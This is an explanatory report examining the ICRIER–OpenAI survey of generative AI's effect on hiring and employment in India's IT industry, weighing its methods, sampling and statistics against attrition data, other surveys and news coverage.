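# The ICRIER–OpenAI Study of AI and Jobs in Indian IT

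## What is the study, and why does it look at Indian IT?

*AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different* studies how generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request, is affecting employment in India's information technology (IT) industry. The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), an economic policy think tank in New Delhi, released it on 14 February 2026. Deepak Mishra, Mansi Kedia, Aarti Reddy, Cledwyn Fernandez and Agrima Khanduri wrote it with support from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 651 people at IT firms in ten Indian cities about hiring, demand for particular occupations, output and training.

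The authors report "no evidence to support apocalyptic predictions of large-scale job losses" and find that total employment in the industry has kept growing. They also find that hiring has slowed, mainly at entry level, which in India means new graduates, or "freshers". Demand is growing fastest, they find, for technical jobs that AI affects heavily, such as software analyst and application developer.

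Most readers learned of these findings through a press release, which is reproduced in Analytics Insight's *India’s IT Sector is Successfully Navigating GenAI Transition* (2026). The release's subtitle refers to AI "not triggering mass lay-off", while the report's own summary refers to job losses. The Press Trust of India, a national news agency, then ran two versions of the story. The first, on Rediff's *AI Impact* page, led with the absence of mass layoffs. The second, a day later, led with fewer openings for young people, as in the headline of Bernama's *AI Adoption Leading To Moderation In Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Both versions are faithful to the release, and defining a few terms helps show how both can be true.

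### Hiring, headcount and exposure

Hiring is the number of people a firm takes on in a period, while headcount is the number it employs at one moment. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 150 leave each year. If it hires 250 people in the first year and 170 in the second, its hiring falls by about a third, but its headcount still rises to 1,100 and then 1,120.

Those 150 yearly departures are attrition, meaning staff who leave, mostly by resigning. In a layoff, the employer ends the job. If the firm hires only 50 people in the third year, it shrinks by 100 without laying anyone off.

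Exposure is how far AI can do or change an occupation's tasks. Respondents in the study rated it from 1 to 5. A high rating does not show whether employers will want more or fewer workers. A developer whose AI tool drafts half the code is highly exposed in either case. Exposure also rarely covers a whole job. Prokerala's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) quotes a white paper in which researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras argue that AI usually automates "a bundle of tasks within a job", and that the size of the bundle varies.

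Whether exposure to AI helps or hurts a worker depends on whether AI complements the work or substitutes for it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from farming in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). When machines did 90% of a farmer's job, they complemented the farmer, who could do ten times as much of the remaining 10% and so became more valuable. Combine harvesters and modern tractors later did nearly everything, substituting for farmers, and farm employment collapsed. Because a technology can move from complement to substitute as it improves, any description of AI as a complement should specify a date.

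### How Indian IT earns its money

Indian IT mostly sells work to foreign clients. *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), a release from the industry's trade association, Nasscom, estimates revenue at $315 billion in FY26 (April 2025 to March 2026). Exports brought in $246 billion of that, or 78%. The industry employs nearly six million people.

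| Segment | What it sells | Estimated FY26 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| IT services | Building, running and maintaining clients' software and systems | $149 billion |
| Engineering and R&D (ER&D) | Designing clients' products and the software inside them | $63 billion |
| Business process management (BPM) | Back-office work and customer support for clients | $59 billion |
| Software products | Software that the firm itself owns | $23 billion |
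| Hardware | Equipment | $21 billion |

Mishra and colleagues divide the industry slightly differently. They have no hardware category, and they count startups separately, although a startup can belong to any of these lines of business. They also write that most ER&D units are popularly known as Global Capability Centres (GCCs). A GCC is an office in India through which a foreign company does its own technology or back-office work, so the two categories overlap only partly. For example, a foreign bank's centre in Bengaluru that processes the bank's payments is a GCC but does no product engineering. GCCs matter here because they serve their parent companies and don't have to win outside customers. Mishra and colleagues note that, for this reason, some employ a great many people while reporting little revenue.

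Firms that do sell to outsiders have traditionally charged for people's time. A vendor that maintains a bank's software with 100 engineers, each billing 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, earns $6 million. To earn $12 million it needs another 100 engineers, so revenue and headcount rise together. To keep the average cost of an engineer low, vendors hired large classes of graduates each year, trained them and set them to work under fewer experienced staff. That practice is now weakening. Business Today's *India adds 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost* (2026) describes employers turning from mass hiring and later training towards candidates who already have specialised AI skills.

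If AI does 30% of the work in that contract, the vendor needs only 70 engineers, and under hourly billing its revenue falls to $4.2 million. The saving goes straight to the client, so the vendor has to find new work or a new way of charging. Under a fixed price, the vendor keeps the saving until the client renegotiates, much as a manufacturer that buys a better machine keeps the saving at least for a while. By FY26, revenue was already growing faster than headcount. Nasscom estimated that revenue rose 6.1% that year and headcount 2.3%, which means revenue per employee rose by about 3.7%. It is unclear how much of that increase came from AI rather than from price changes or a different mix of work.

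### Why the authors looked here

The study calls Indian IT "ground zero" for the debate on AI and jobs. India has nearly five million software developers, by the authors' count the world's largest and fastest-growing developer community. Many of them do work whose steps can be written down and recur from client to client, such as writing routine code and checking it against a specification. Generative AI is good at this kind of work. Investors seem to agree, since the authors observe that Indian IT shares fall whenever a major advance in AI is announced.

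Mishra and colleagues chose Indian IT largely because they believed it would show both the greatest productivity gains from AI and the highest risk of displacement. They write that the link they found between exposure to AI and rising demand "took us by surprise". If AI is not destroying jobs on a large scale in this industry, it is harder to believe that it is doing so where work is less codifiable.

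An Indian developer costs much less than an American one, so an employer saves less by replacing her with AI. The ICRIER–OpenAI study acknowledges that adoption may be faster in richer countries. But most clients of Indian firms are in those countries, and they can compare a vendor's invoice with the cost of doing the work at home with AI. It isn't clear which pressure is stronger, so "ground zero" is a fair description of the tasks in Indian IT, but it is less certain that it fits the incentives to automate them.

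### The warnings the study answers

The study compares its findings with a series of public predictions, several of which are milder or longer-term than it makes them sound.

Amodei's warning dates from 28 May 2025, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The ICRIER–OpenAI study dates the warning to 2024 and cites his January 2026 essay, which itself places it in 2025. Counted from May 2025, the forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, so the study's survey, which closed in January 2026, ended before that period began. Amodei also writes in the essay that AI is probably not displacing jobs yet, so his view of the present hardly differs from the study's.

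The 2025 Axios article also says that Amodei and others fear employers will first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only then replace existing workers. A survey that finds slower entry-level hiring without mass layoffs is about as consistent with the first step of that sequence as with a mild adjustment without heavy job losses.

The study makes Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), sound more alarming than she was. It paraphrases her as saying that an AI "tsunami" could *replace* a large share of the world's jobs. Fortune (2026), the source it cites, reports that she said in Davos on 23 January 2026 that AI is likely to *affect* around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% globally, with roughly half of the exposed workers standing to benefit. In a longer transcript from Arise News, she explains that "affected" means "either enhanced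 or eliminated or transformed" and observes that total employment seems to be rising slightly. She was worried about young people because AI removes the tasks that usually make up entry-level jobs, which is close to what the study itself found.

The quotation from Vinod Khosla, an American venture capitalist born in India, is accurate. Kannan (2025), in *AI will replace India’s IT & BPO roles in five years*, reported that he told a group of Indian startup founders on 24 September 2025 that "all IT services will be replaced in the next five years", which means by September 2030. He said the same of business process outsourcing (BPO), the older name for much of BPM, and guessed that 80% of the people doing a given job might be replaced. This is the only prediction specifically about Indian IT, and the most extreme. The study leaves out his suggestion in the same talk that India could become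 the world's hub for helping companies adopt AI.

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, had made a more conditional forecast. Its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) says that by 2031 India could see either job losses in the technology sector or new AI-enabled work for young people, depending on choices made now.

### "This time is no different"

The title reflects an argument from history. Steam engines, power looms, electricity, cars and the internet were general-purpose technologies, meaning they changed production across the whole economy. Each destroyed particular jobs but also made things cheaper, so people bought more of them and of other things, and the extra demand employed more people than the machines had displaced. Predictions of permanent mass unemployment were wrong every time. Mishra and colleagues expect generative AI to follow the same course,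 replacing a significant number of workers at first but leading to net job growth later.

They concede that AI differs from earlier technologies in that it affects non-routine, highly skilled mental work and firms are adopting it extraordinarily quickly. They also write that their conclusions may need to be revised if use of generative AI expands dramatically, or if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and capable humanoid robots become widespread.

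Amodei accepts the history but rejects the inference that people displaced by AI will find new work too. He notes that around 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms; the share is now in the low single digits, and the displaced found work in factories and then in offices. They could do so because each machine could do only a small part of what people can do. He claims that AI is coming to match human mental ability in general, so it will also be good at the new jobs that would otherwise absorb the people it displaces. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will keep some large field of work in which AI is worse or more expensive than they are. A survey of firms in the winter of 2025–26 can show whether the losses had begun, but it cannot settle that question. The study's summary is more careful than its title on this point, since it says there is no evidence "yet" that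 this time is different.

### The week of the release

ICRIER published the study on a Saturday, two days before the India AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi. The summit was scheduled for 16 to 20 February, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, spoke on the first day by video link. Semafor's *India warns over AI’s threat to youth population* (2026) reported his argument that AI will help ageing rich countries by making a shrinking workforce more productive, but makes things harder for a country like India, which must create eight million jobs a year. He had given business leaders the same figure in 2025 and cautioned them about deploying AI at labour's expense, according to Outlook Business' *CEA Nageswaran Urges India Inc to Balance AI Ambitions* (2025).

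According to LatestLY (2026), he traced the problem to gaps in skills and training that keep most young Indians out of productive work, and did not blame AI for all of it. He said that AI could either reinforce or undermine the country's prospects, and that "the outcome will not be accidental".

Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same argument as the study's title at the summit. He said AI would definitely affect the job market, "but we always find new things to do", according to Reuters' *Altman warns of job losses, hails India’s influence at AI summit* (2026). Semafor had reported Amodei's view that people and AI working together do better than either alone for now, but that this period will probably be short.

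## How was the survey done, and whom does it represent?

Eval 360, a survey firm working for ICRIER, approached close to 6,500 people at Indian IT companies between November 2025 and January 2026. It closed the survey once 651 of them had answered, a response rate of about 10%. About 72% of the interviews were done in person, with the questions shown to respondents on a tablet, and the rest were done online with a shared screen. Mishra and colleagues write that letting people see the questions helped improve the answers.

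The 651 respondents came from 620 firms, because the interviewers spoke to more than one person at some of the larger companies. The press release that Analytics Insight carried and the agency story on Rediff both refer to "650 IT firms", and Mishra and colleagues write of "651 IT firms" on ICRIER's web page. The difference of about 5% is too small to change most of the results much. But a share "of firms" in the study is a share of respondents, some of whom were not describing a whole firm.

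In a company with several offices, respondents answered for their own office unless they worked at headquarters and had an overview of the whole organisation. Mishra and colleagues sensibly reasoned that people knew more about how their own site used AI than about the rest of the company. But the questions about size refer to the whole company, so a respondent in a 300-person Pune office of a company with 40,000 staff would be classed under "very large" firms while describing hiring only in that office. The researchers don't report how many respondents answered for a single office.

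The ICRIER–OpenAI study doesn't report the respondents' positions, although the survey form has a space for them. A head of recruitment and a software engineer would know very different things about a firm's hiring. For comparison, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), during the same three months as ICRIER's survey. In the American and British parts, recruiters first telephoned people to confirm their position and company. Over 90% of the British respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. ICRIER's face-to-face interviews offer some protection against impostors, but readers can't tell from them how senior the respondents were.

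### Who is in the sample?

The table breaks down the sample by the annual revenue and number of employees that respondents reported for their companies. A crore is ten million, so ₹10 crore is 100 million rupees.

| Size label | Annual revenue | Share of answers | Employees | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under ₹10 crore | 15.7% | Under 100 | 17.2% |
| Small | ₹10 crore to under ₹100 crore | 31.2% | 100–500 | 32.3% |
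| Medium | ₹100 crore to under ₹500 crore | 34.2% | 501–1,000 | 26.6% |
| Large | ₹500 crore to under ₹1,000 crore | 3.1% | 1,001–10,000 | 9.5% |
| Very large | ₹1,000 crore or more | 15.9% | Over 10,000 | 14.3% |

The ICRIER–OpenAI study uses its own thresholds, which don't exactly match official definitions. It attributes the gap between the two "large" figures partly to GCCs with many staff and little revenue. A misprint in the questionnaire also gives the "large" revenue band as both at least 500 crore and at least 1,000 crore, so a firm above 1,000 crore fitted two boxes.

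The answers came from Mumbai (101), Bengaluru (100), Pune (99), Hyderabad (86), Chennai (83), the Delhi region (80), Kolkata (27), and Ahmedabad, Jaipur and Chandigarh (25 each). These round numbers suggest that the interviewers had a target for each city, though the study doesn't mention one. Targets would be a reasonable way to include smaller centres, but they would also mean that the researchers chose the mix of cities, which may differ from the industry's own. For example, Bengaluru, the best-known centre of Indian IT, has almost the same weight as Pune.

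Mishra and colleagues say they selected the sample for "adequate representation across firm size, region, and business type". They don't explain where the 6,500 names came from or whether they picked them at random. They also don't break the sample down by line of business, so readers can't tell whether GCCs make up 5% of it or 40%.

The ICRIER–OpenAI study calls its sample "broadly representative of India's IT ecosystem", then concedes in the next paragraph that it is "not fully representative of the entire sector". The two phrases are compatible, but only the second is easy to defend. To support the first, the study gives the sample's shares by size but not the industry's shares for comparison. Yotzov and colleagues, by contrast, compare their American sample with all US firms by industry and region, and check ten years of answers from their American and British panels against national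 output and employment.

### What did the questionnaire ask?

The form has 16 numbered questions and takes about half an hour. These are the ones that bear on the number of jobs:

| Subject | Answers on offer | Period |
|---|---|---|
| How AI has changed the organisation's hiring | Increased, decreased, no major change | None stated |
| Team size in the divisions that AI affects most | Increased or decreased (modestly or significantly), remained the same | "After the introduction of AI" |
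| Demand for each of 14 occupations due to AI | Decreased, remained the same, increased a little, increased a lot, don't know | None stated |
| Employment at entry, middle and senior level | Increase, decrease, remain the same | Last 24 months |
| AI's expected effect on the total workforce | Increase or decrease (slight or significant), no major change | Next two years |

All five questions ask for a direction of change. Most of the others offer lists to choose from, on topics such as the skills in demand and the obstacles to adapting the workforce. The only amounts the form asks for are the firm's size, its revenue and the share of staff with AI training, all in broad bands. An average change in team size of −0.5, for example, is an average of the number codes given to the answers. It lies halfway between "remained the same" and "decreased modestly", and cannot be converted into a percentage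 or a number of people.

The questionnaire has no questions about layoffs, dismissals or past changes in the firm's total headcount, although it does cover how AI will change that total in future. Respondents could report their firm's size only as a broad band, and had nowhere to enter how many workers it had hired or lost.

The most widely reported finding, the press release's statement that AI is "not triggering mass lay-off", cannot rest on respondents' answers about layoffs, because the standard questions didn't cover them. The survey does provide some indirect evidence, since many more respondents would presumably have reported significantly smaller teams if most firms had been dismissing large numbers of people. But respondents would give the same answer whether their team shrank because the firm dismissed people or because it didn't replace people who resigned. Yotzov and colleagues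 asked some British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce how much of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and how much from more people leaving. A similar question in the Indian survey would have helped a good deal.

Mishra and colleagues kept the form simple for practical reasons. A longer one that demanded exact staff figures might well have produced far fewer answers. They developed the form with people from Nasscom, Infosys, HCLTech, Tech Mahindra and other companies, then piloted it to get as many responses as possible. They report that all respondents answered every question. They asked about both occupations and business divisions, partly because some of the people they consulted found divisions easier to discuss. This also let them check one set of answers against the other. To their knowledge, nobody had systematically surveyed India's IT industry about AI's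 effects on hiring, productivity and skills before.

A survey can ask about amounts without asking for exact figures. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, offered 734 American financial executives bands such as "decreased somewhat (−1 to −5%)". Choosing that answer is hardly more work than choosing "decreased modestly", and it means the same thing to everyone. In the ICRIER survey, one manager could call a 5% cut modest and another significant.

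### Counting firms and counting workers

The study counts each answer equally, whatever the size of the firm. In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, nine might have 200 employees each and grow by 10%, adding 180 jobs, while the tenth has 100,000 employees and shrinks by 2%, losing 2,000. A survey that asked only whether each firm grew or shrank would find that 90% grew, even though the industry lost 1,820 jobs. A 2% cut at a very large firm is realistic, since Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, announced a cut of about that size in 2025.

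Counting firms rather than jobs could also exaggerate a slowdown when most firms report hiring less. If the nine small firms shrink by 10% and the giant grows by 2%, 90% of firms are shrinking while the industry gains 1,820 jobs.

The biggest firms in the ICRIER sample supplied 14% of the answers but employ a much larger share of the workers. Their share of the workers would be smallest if every firm in the top employee band had barely more than 10,000 employees, every other firm was at the upper limit of its band, and all 31 repeat answers came from the top band. Even then, the biggest firms would employ about 620,000 of 1.53 million people, or 40%, and their real share is probably well above that.

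Baslandze and colleagues found a real case of the same problem. Half of their respondents wrote that AI would not replace any roles at their company, and another 6% were unsure. Smaller firms expected AI to add slightly to their employment in 2026, while firms with at least 500 employees expected it to cut theirs by 0.7% on average. The researchers weighted the answers to match the mix of firms in the US economy, then by each firm's employment, and arrived at an expected net loss of about 502,000 jobs, or just under 0.4% of the workforce.

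Weighting can change other results just as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function that winter, counting each firm once. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share to 32%.

The share of American firms that used AI in a business function that winter was 18% with each firm counted once and 32% with firms weighted by number of employees.

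Mishra and colleagues report no weighting. They do break some results down by revenue, and the share of respondents reporting a decrease in hiring is between 62% and 67% in every size group, so weighting by size would hardly change the overall figure. It would still not show how many jobs each answer represents.

### Who didn't answer, and what respondents couldn't know

Nine in ten of the people approached didn't take part. This distorts the results only if they differ from the people who did, but a modest difference in willingness is enough. Suppose that half of the 6,500 worked at firms that were cutting staff, and that 7% of them agreed to an interview, against 13% of the others. Only 35% of the 650 responses would then come from firms that were cutting staff. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened. The form includes a promise of anonymity but begins with spaces for the respondent's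 name, company and mobile number, which could make people at struggling firms more reluctant to talk.

The survey also has no comparison group. The questionnaire doesn't record whether or when a firm started using AI, so Mishra and colleagues couldn't isolate AI's effect by comparing firms that adopted it with similar firms that didn't, or the same firms before and after adoption. Respondents instead had to judge how much their firm would have hired without AI. That was difficult because, as Mishra and colleagues note, revenue growth at listed IT companies had fallen from double to single digits after the pandemic boom. Firms with weaker sales growth might have hired less even without AI.

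Baslandze and colleagues see an advantage in asking executives directly, since ordinary employment figures mix the effect of AI with many other forces. That is a fair point, but an executive may not be able to separate those forces either. ICRIER also worded some questions as if AI must have an effect. The list of divisions that AI affects has no "none" option, and in an open question ICRIER asks which traditional roles or skills "are being phased out or reduced". The open question probably prompts negative answers, so the wording doesn't consistently favour a positive result.

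The survey's reliance on respondents' memory is another weakness. The question about entry, middle and senior staff covers 24 months, back to the winter of 2023–24, and doesn't mention AI. The phrase "after the introduction of AI", used elsewhere, could mean three years at one firm and six months at another.

Firms that had closed before the survey could not answer, so the results miss any jobs that disappeared with them. Mishra and colleagues discuss only the opposite gap, arguing that the survey probably underestimates job creation because it misses startups that don't exist yet. Yotzov and colleagues give a similar warning about new firms in their own survey. The ICRIER survey provides no way to tell which gap is larger.

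### What can directions of change show?

Mishra and colleagues give no margins of error. If the sample were random, a result near 50% would have a margin of about 4 percentage points. The margin would be about 10 points for the roughly 93 respondents at firms with more than 10,000 employees, and about 20 for the 25 in Jaipur. These margins account only for chance variation in who was sampled. Differences in sampling methods and question wording can affect results far more. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of American firms were using some form of AI, while the Census Bureau's figure for the same winter was 18%.

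Economists have long used surveys of this kind. The usual way to read them is to subtract the share of firms reporting a decrease from the share reporting an increase, as Pinto and Waddell (2022) explain in *Why Use a Diffusion Index?* In their example, 63 of 132 firms added staff and 25 cut staff, which gives an index of 29. On ICRIER's hiring question, 24% of firms reported an increase and 65% a decrease, which gives −41. Even with a margin of error of about 7 points, chance alone would not explain a balance so far below zero.

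Pinto and Waddell also report that swings in US employment growth come mostly from changes in how many firms are growing or shrinking, and less from how much each firm changes. That is why surveys of only the direction of change track employment well, though they track wages poorly. This is a reason to take the ICRIER answers seriously. But the American surveys repeat the same question every month, so economists can see the index rise and fall. ICRIER has only one round, so there is no earlier reading to compare with the −41.

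Comparisons within the survey, such as the difference between the answers for entry-level and senior staff, are more trustworthy than the individual percentages. The same people answered about both levels, so a respondent who was generally gloomy, or generally enthusiastic about AI, would tend to shift both answers in the same direction.

Knowing only the direction of change is least informative when a few firms change a great deal. *Understanding Diffusion Indexes* (Pinto, 2025) distinguishes how many firms change from how much they change, and gives the pandemic recession as a case when the size of the changes became especially important. Sudden, deep job cuts at a handful of India's largest IT employers would be another such case, and this survey could easily miss them.

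## How can most firms be hiring less without mass layoffs?

Among ICRIER's respondents, 65% said AI had reduced their organisation's hiring. The table, from Mishra and colleagues, shows that result alongside the answers about employment at entry, middle and senior level. The balance is again the share reporting an increase minus the share reporting a decrease.

| | Increased | No change | Decreased | Balance |
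|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, as a result of AI | 24% | 11% | 65% | −41 |
| Entry-level employment, last 24 months | 35% | 10% | 55% | −20 |
| Mid-level employment, last 24 months | 42% | 33% | 25% | +17 |
| Senior employment, last 24 months | 4% | 82% | 14% | −10 |

The study's text describes senior employment as largely stable and mentions only the 82% of respondents who reported having about as many senior staff as before. The chart beside it shows that 14% reported a decrease and 4% an increase, so decreases were more than three times as common as increases.

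The hiring question is about how many people firms recruit, while the question about levels is about how many staff they have. Mishra and colleagues blur the two when they write that mid-level positions "display more hiring than firing". A firm can gain mid-level staff by promoting juniors, without hiring anyone at that level, and Indian IT had an unusual number of juniors to promote. *IT sector creates half a million jobs in FY22, surpasses earlier estimates*, on the Indian government business site IndBiz, reports that the industry added more than 500,000 jobs that year and that freshers took most of them.

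Suppose a firm counts people as mid-level after three years. Its FY22 recruits would have become mid-level between April 2024 and March 2025, within the survey's 24 months, and its later graduate intakes were smaller. That firm would report fewer entry-level staff and more mid-level staff even if AI had changed nothing. The questionnaire doesn't define the levels or include questions about promotions, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from promotions and smaller intakes.

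Nor do the answers for the three levels add up to a total. A firm with fewer juniors and more mid-level staff may have grown or shrunk. The published percentages only set wide limits:

- The shares reporting an increase add up to 81%, so at least 19% of respondents reported no increase at any level. At most 10% can have reported no change at every level, because only 10% did so for entry-level staff. That leaves at least 9% whose workforce must have shrunk.
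- The shares reporting a decrease add up to 94%, so up to 94% of respondents could have had a shrinking workforce.

ICRIER could narrow that range a great deal by publishing how many respondents gave each combination of answers.

### Do large firms differ from small ones?

An appendix to the study breaks down two of the results by annual revenue. It puts all firms with at least ₹500 crore into a single "large" group.

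| Annual revenue | Hiring decreased | Hiring increased | Entry-level employment decreased | Entry-level employment increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under ₹10 crore) | 65% | 28% | 50% | 37% |
| Small (₹10 crore to under ₹100 crore) | 62% | 26% | 57% | 35% |
| Medium (₹100 crore to under ₹500 crore) | 67% | 22% | 54% | 41% |
| Large (₹500 crore or more) | 67% | 18% | 60% | 20% |

Firms of every size were about equally likely to report less hiring, although the share reporting more hiring fell steadily as firm size increased. The entry-level answers vary more with firm size, with a balance of −40 at large firms and about −16 at all the others combined. The large-firm group has only about 124 respondents, but chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide in a random sample.

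Weighting each firm's answer by its number of employees would probably make the entry-level hiring result look worse than 55% of firms down and 35% up, because large firms employ so many of the workers.

### How far can hiring fall before a firm shrinks?

Attrition is part of the answer. About 13% of staff leave India's five largest IT companies (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, the "top five") each year. Attrition had settled near that level by the end of 2023, according to *Indian IT Services Industry* (2024), an analysis by the credit-rating agency ICRA. It has barely changed since. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) puts TCS's attrition at 13.3% for the year to September 2026.

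Take a firm with 10,000 employees that hired 2,000 people last year. At 13% attrition, 1,300 people leave this year. The outcome depends on how many it hires:

| People hired this year | Change in hiring | Headcount at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | −25% | 10,200 |
| 1,350 | −33% | 10,050 |
| 1,000 | −50% | 9,700 |
| None | −100% | 8,700 |

In all four cases, the firm lays no one off but would tell ICRIER that its hiring had decreased. It still grows in the first two. If it hired nobody for a second year, it would have 7,569 employees, almost a quarter fewer than at the start, still without layoffs.

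A firm that was growing fast can cut hiring further before it starts to shrink. The firm in the example hired 700 more people than it needed to replace leavers, so it could cut hiring by 35% without shrinking. A firm growing by 2.3% a year, the industry's overall rate in FY26, hires about 15.3% of its workforce annually, so a 15% cut in hiring is enough to end its growth. So although 65% of respondents reported less hiring, the survey can't show whether the industry was growing or shrinking.

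Indian IT has recently seen less hiring without mass layoffs. In FY24, headcount fell by 13,249 at TCS, 25,994 at Infosys and 24,516 at Wipro, or about 64,000 in all. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the companies had hired fewer people than left and had not necessarily laid anyone off. Nasscom still estimated that the industry as a whole gained 60,000 jobs that year, according to Deccan Herald.

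A company can also lay off staff and grow soon afterwards. TCS decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people, but by September 2026 its headcount had risen for three straight quarters, as Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports.

Mishra and colleagues misstate their finding when they write that "six out of ten firms are not hiring". They then explain that this only means hiring has slowed, which is what respondents reported. If six in ten firms had stopped hiring, each would be losing about an eighth of its staff every year. The authors are right that slower hiring doesn't imply falling employment, but it doesn't imply rising employment either.

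### Three claims that the coverage merges

News coverage of the study tends to treat three different claims as one: that AI has not caused mass layoffs, that total employment has not fallen, and that AI has not affected jobs.

The evidence on mass layoffs is indirect, because the questionnaire didn't ask about layoffs. The claim that there were no mass layoffs is also vague, because "mass" isn't defined. Most people would use the word for the 20,000 layoffs at TCS, the industry's largest employer. But those jobs were only about 0.3% of the industry's total, so the claim can still be true of the industry as a whole.

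The claim that total employment is still growing comes from the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), the government's household survey of employment, rather than from the study's own survey. The latest PLFS round available to Mishra and colleagues was for 2023–24. They write that their survey and national statistics both point to slower growth, not a reduction, which makes growth sound like a result of their survey. The Bridge Chronicle's *India’s IT Industry Adopts Generative AI While Avoiding Large-Scale Job Losses* gives the same impression by describing the survey and then reporting that the study finds employment still growing.

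Nasscom's more recent estimate of 2.3% growth in FY26 does support them. So total employment probably grew while ICRIER was doing its interviews, though the interviews are not evidence of it.

In the study, 89% of respondents said AI had changed their hiring in one direction or the other. Some coverage still comes close to claiming that AI has had no effect on jobs. Kotak Neo, a stockbroker's site, headlined its article *AI Is Boosting Productivity, Not Cutting Jobs*. On India.com, *Is AI causing mass job loss in Indian IT sector* (2026) refers to "only marginal changes" in entry-level hiring and to growing demand for senior staff, although more than half of respondents reported fewer entry-level staff, and more respondents reported a decrease in senior staff than an increase.

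*India's IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition*, a story from the news agency IANS, makes a milder error. Following the press release, it says that mid-level and senior hiring "remained stable", but only a third of respondents reported no change at mid-level, and 42% reported growth.

### AI, or the end of the pandemic boom?

Only the hiring question names AI as the cause, but Mishra and colleagues also present the changes at each job level over the last 24 months as effects of generative AI. They write that the shift from entry-level to mid-level staff suggests generative AI is beginning to transform the workforce. They also point to slower growth after the pandemic boom. According to the press release, as quoted by Bernama, the slowdown matches broader trends since the pandemic and "cannot be attributed to AI adoption alone".

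The top five IT firms added a net 349,000 employees in FY22, according to ICRA. Headcount growth was already slowing by the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so generative AI cannot have started the slowdown. From the last quarter of 2022, the firms' combined headcount fell for seven quarters in a row, by about 80,000 in total.

ICRA gives three other reasons. Clients in the United States and Europe postponed non-essential technology projects. The companies put spare staff from the boom to work before recruiting more. And fewer employees were resigning.

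The drop in resignations could explain a good deal of the fall in hiring. Attrition at the top five peaked at about 23% in the first half of 2022. At that rate, a firm of 10,000 people has to hire 2,300 a year to stay the same size, but at 13% it needs only 1,300. Its hiring can therefore fall by 43% with no change in headcount, even if it uses no AI. ICRIER's hiring question doesn't specify a period, so some respondents may well have been comparing the present with the boom.

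Revenue per employee also shows little sign of AI before 2024. It stayed near $50,000 at the top five firms from FY20 to FY24. If AI had been letting them do the same work with fewer people, it should have risen, unless they passed the savings on to clients through lower prices. In December 2024, ICRA still expected AI's effect on productivity to become visible "over the next few years", but it predicted that firms would hire fewer new graduates than before the pandemic as they trained existing staff to use AI.

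AI may have contributed more to the slowdown by the winter of 2025–26, when ICRIER did its survey. By then the tools had improved and revenue was growing faster than headcount. Most likely, weak demand and low attrition started the slowdown and AI later prolonged it, but neither ICRA's figures nor the survey shows how much each contributed.

If respondents were right about why hiring slowed, AI has already reduced it at about two-thirds of the firms, a large effect for a technology at an early stage. The survey exaggerates the harm if many of them blamed AI for a slowdown that had other causes. But the same people also judged whether AI had raised demand for software developers, and they could have mistaken the cause there too. Anyone who discounts their answers about hiring would need a reason to accept their answers about demand.

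### Was the slowdown "modest"?

On ICRIER's website, Mishra and colleagues describe a "fairly modest though broad-based moderation in hiring". The survey supports "broad-based", since firms of every size were about equally likely to report a decrease, but it can't show that the decline was modest because the hiring question recorded only the direction of change.

The authors may have been thinking of the question about team size, which did distinguish modest from significant changes. Average scores ranged from −0.15 to −0.70, where −1 means a modest decrease. But a modest change in headcount can require a drastic change in hiring. With 13% attrition, a firm of 10,000 that wants to grow by 2% hires 1,500 people. If it decides to shrink by 3% instead, which its managers would call modest, it hires 1,000, a third fewer.

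In February 2026 Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, said that campus recruitment "has come down significantly from where it used to be", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. In October, however, Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that overall IT hiring had declined by 3%, which sounds modest. Both could be right if most of the decline came earlier or mainly affected new graduates. The survey alone shows that the slowdown was widespread, but not how large it was.

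### What do firms expect over the next two years?

ICRIER also asked respondents how they expected AI to affect the size of their workforce over the next two years, roughly until the winter of 2027–28. The largest group, 44%, expected no major change, while 28% expected growth (11% significant, 17% slight) and 27% expected a decline (10% significant, 17% slight).

These answers are far more balanced than the ones about hiring. At least about 38% of respondents must have said that AI had reduced their hiring but would not shrink their workforce, even if everyone who expected a decline also reported reduced hiring. That makes sense if they were hiring roughly enough people to replace those who left. A firm that used to grow and now expects to stay the same size has to hire fewer people each year than it did while growing.

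Mishra and colleagues conclude that firms don't foresee "dramatic AI-driven employment contractions". Most answers fit that conclusion, but one respondent in ten expected a significant decrease. The study doesn't break down these expectations by firm size. If that tenth includes several of the largest employers, the industry could lose jobs even though optimists slightly outnumber pessimists.

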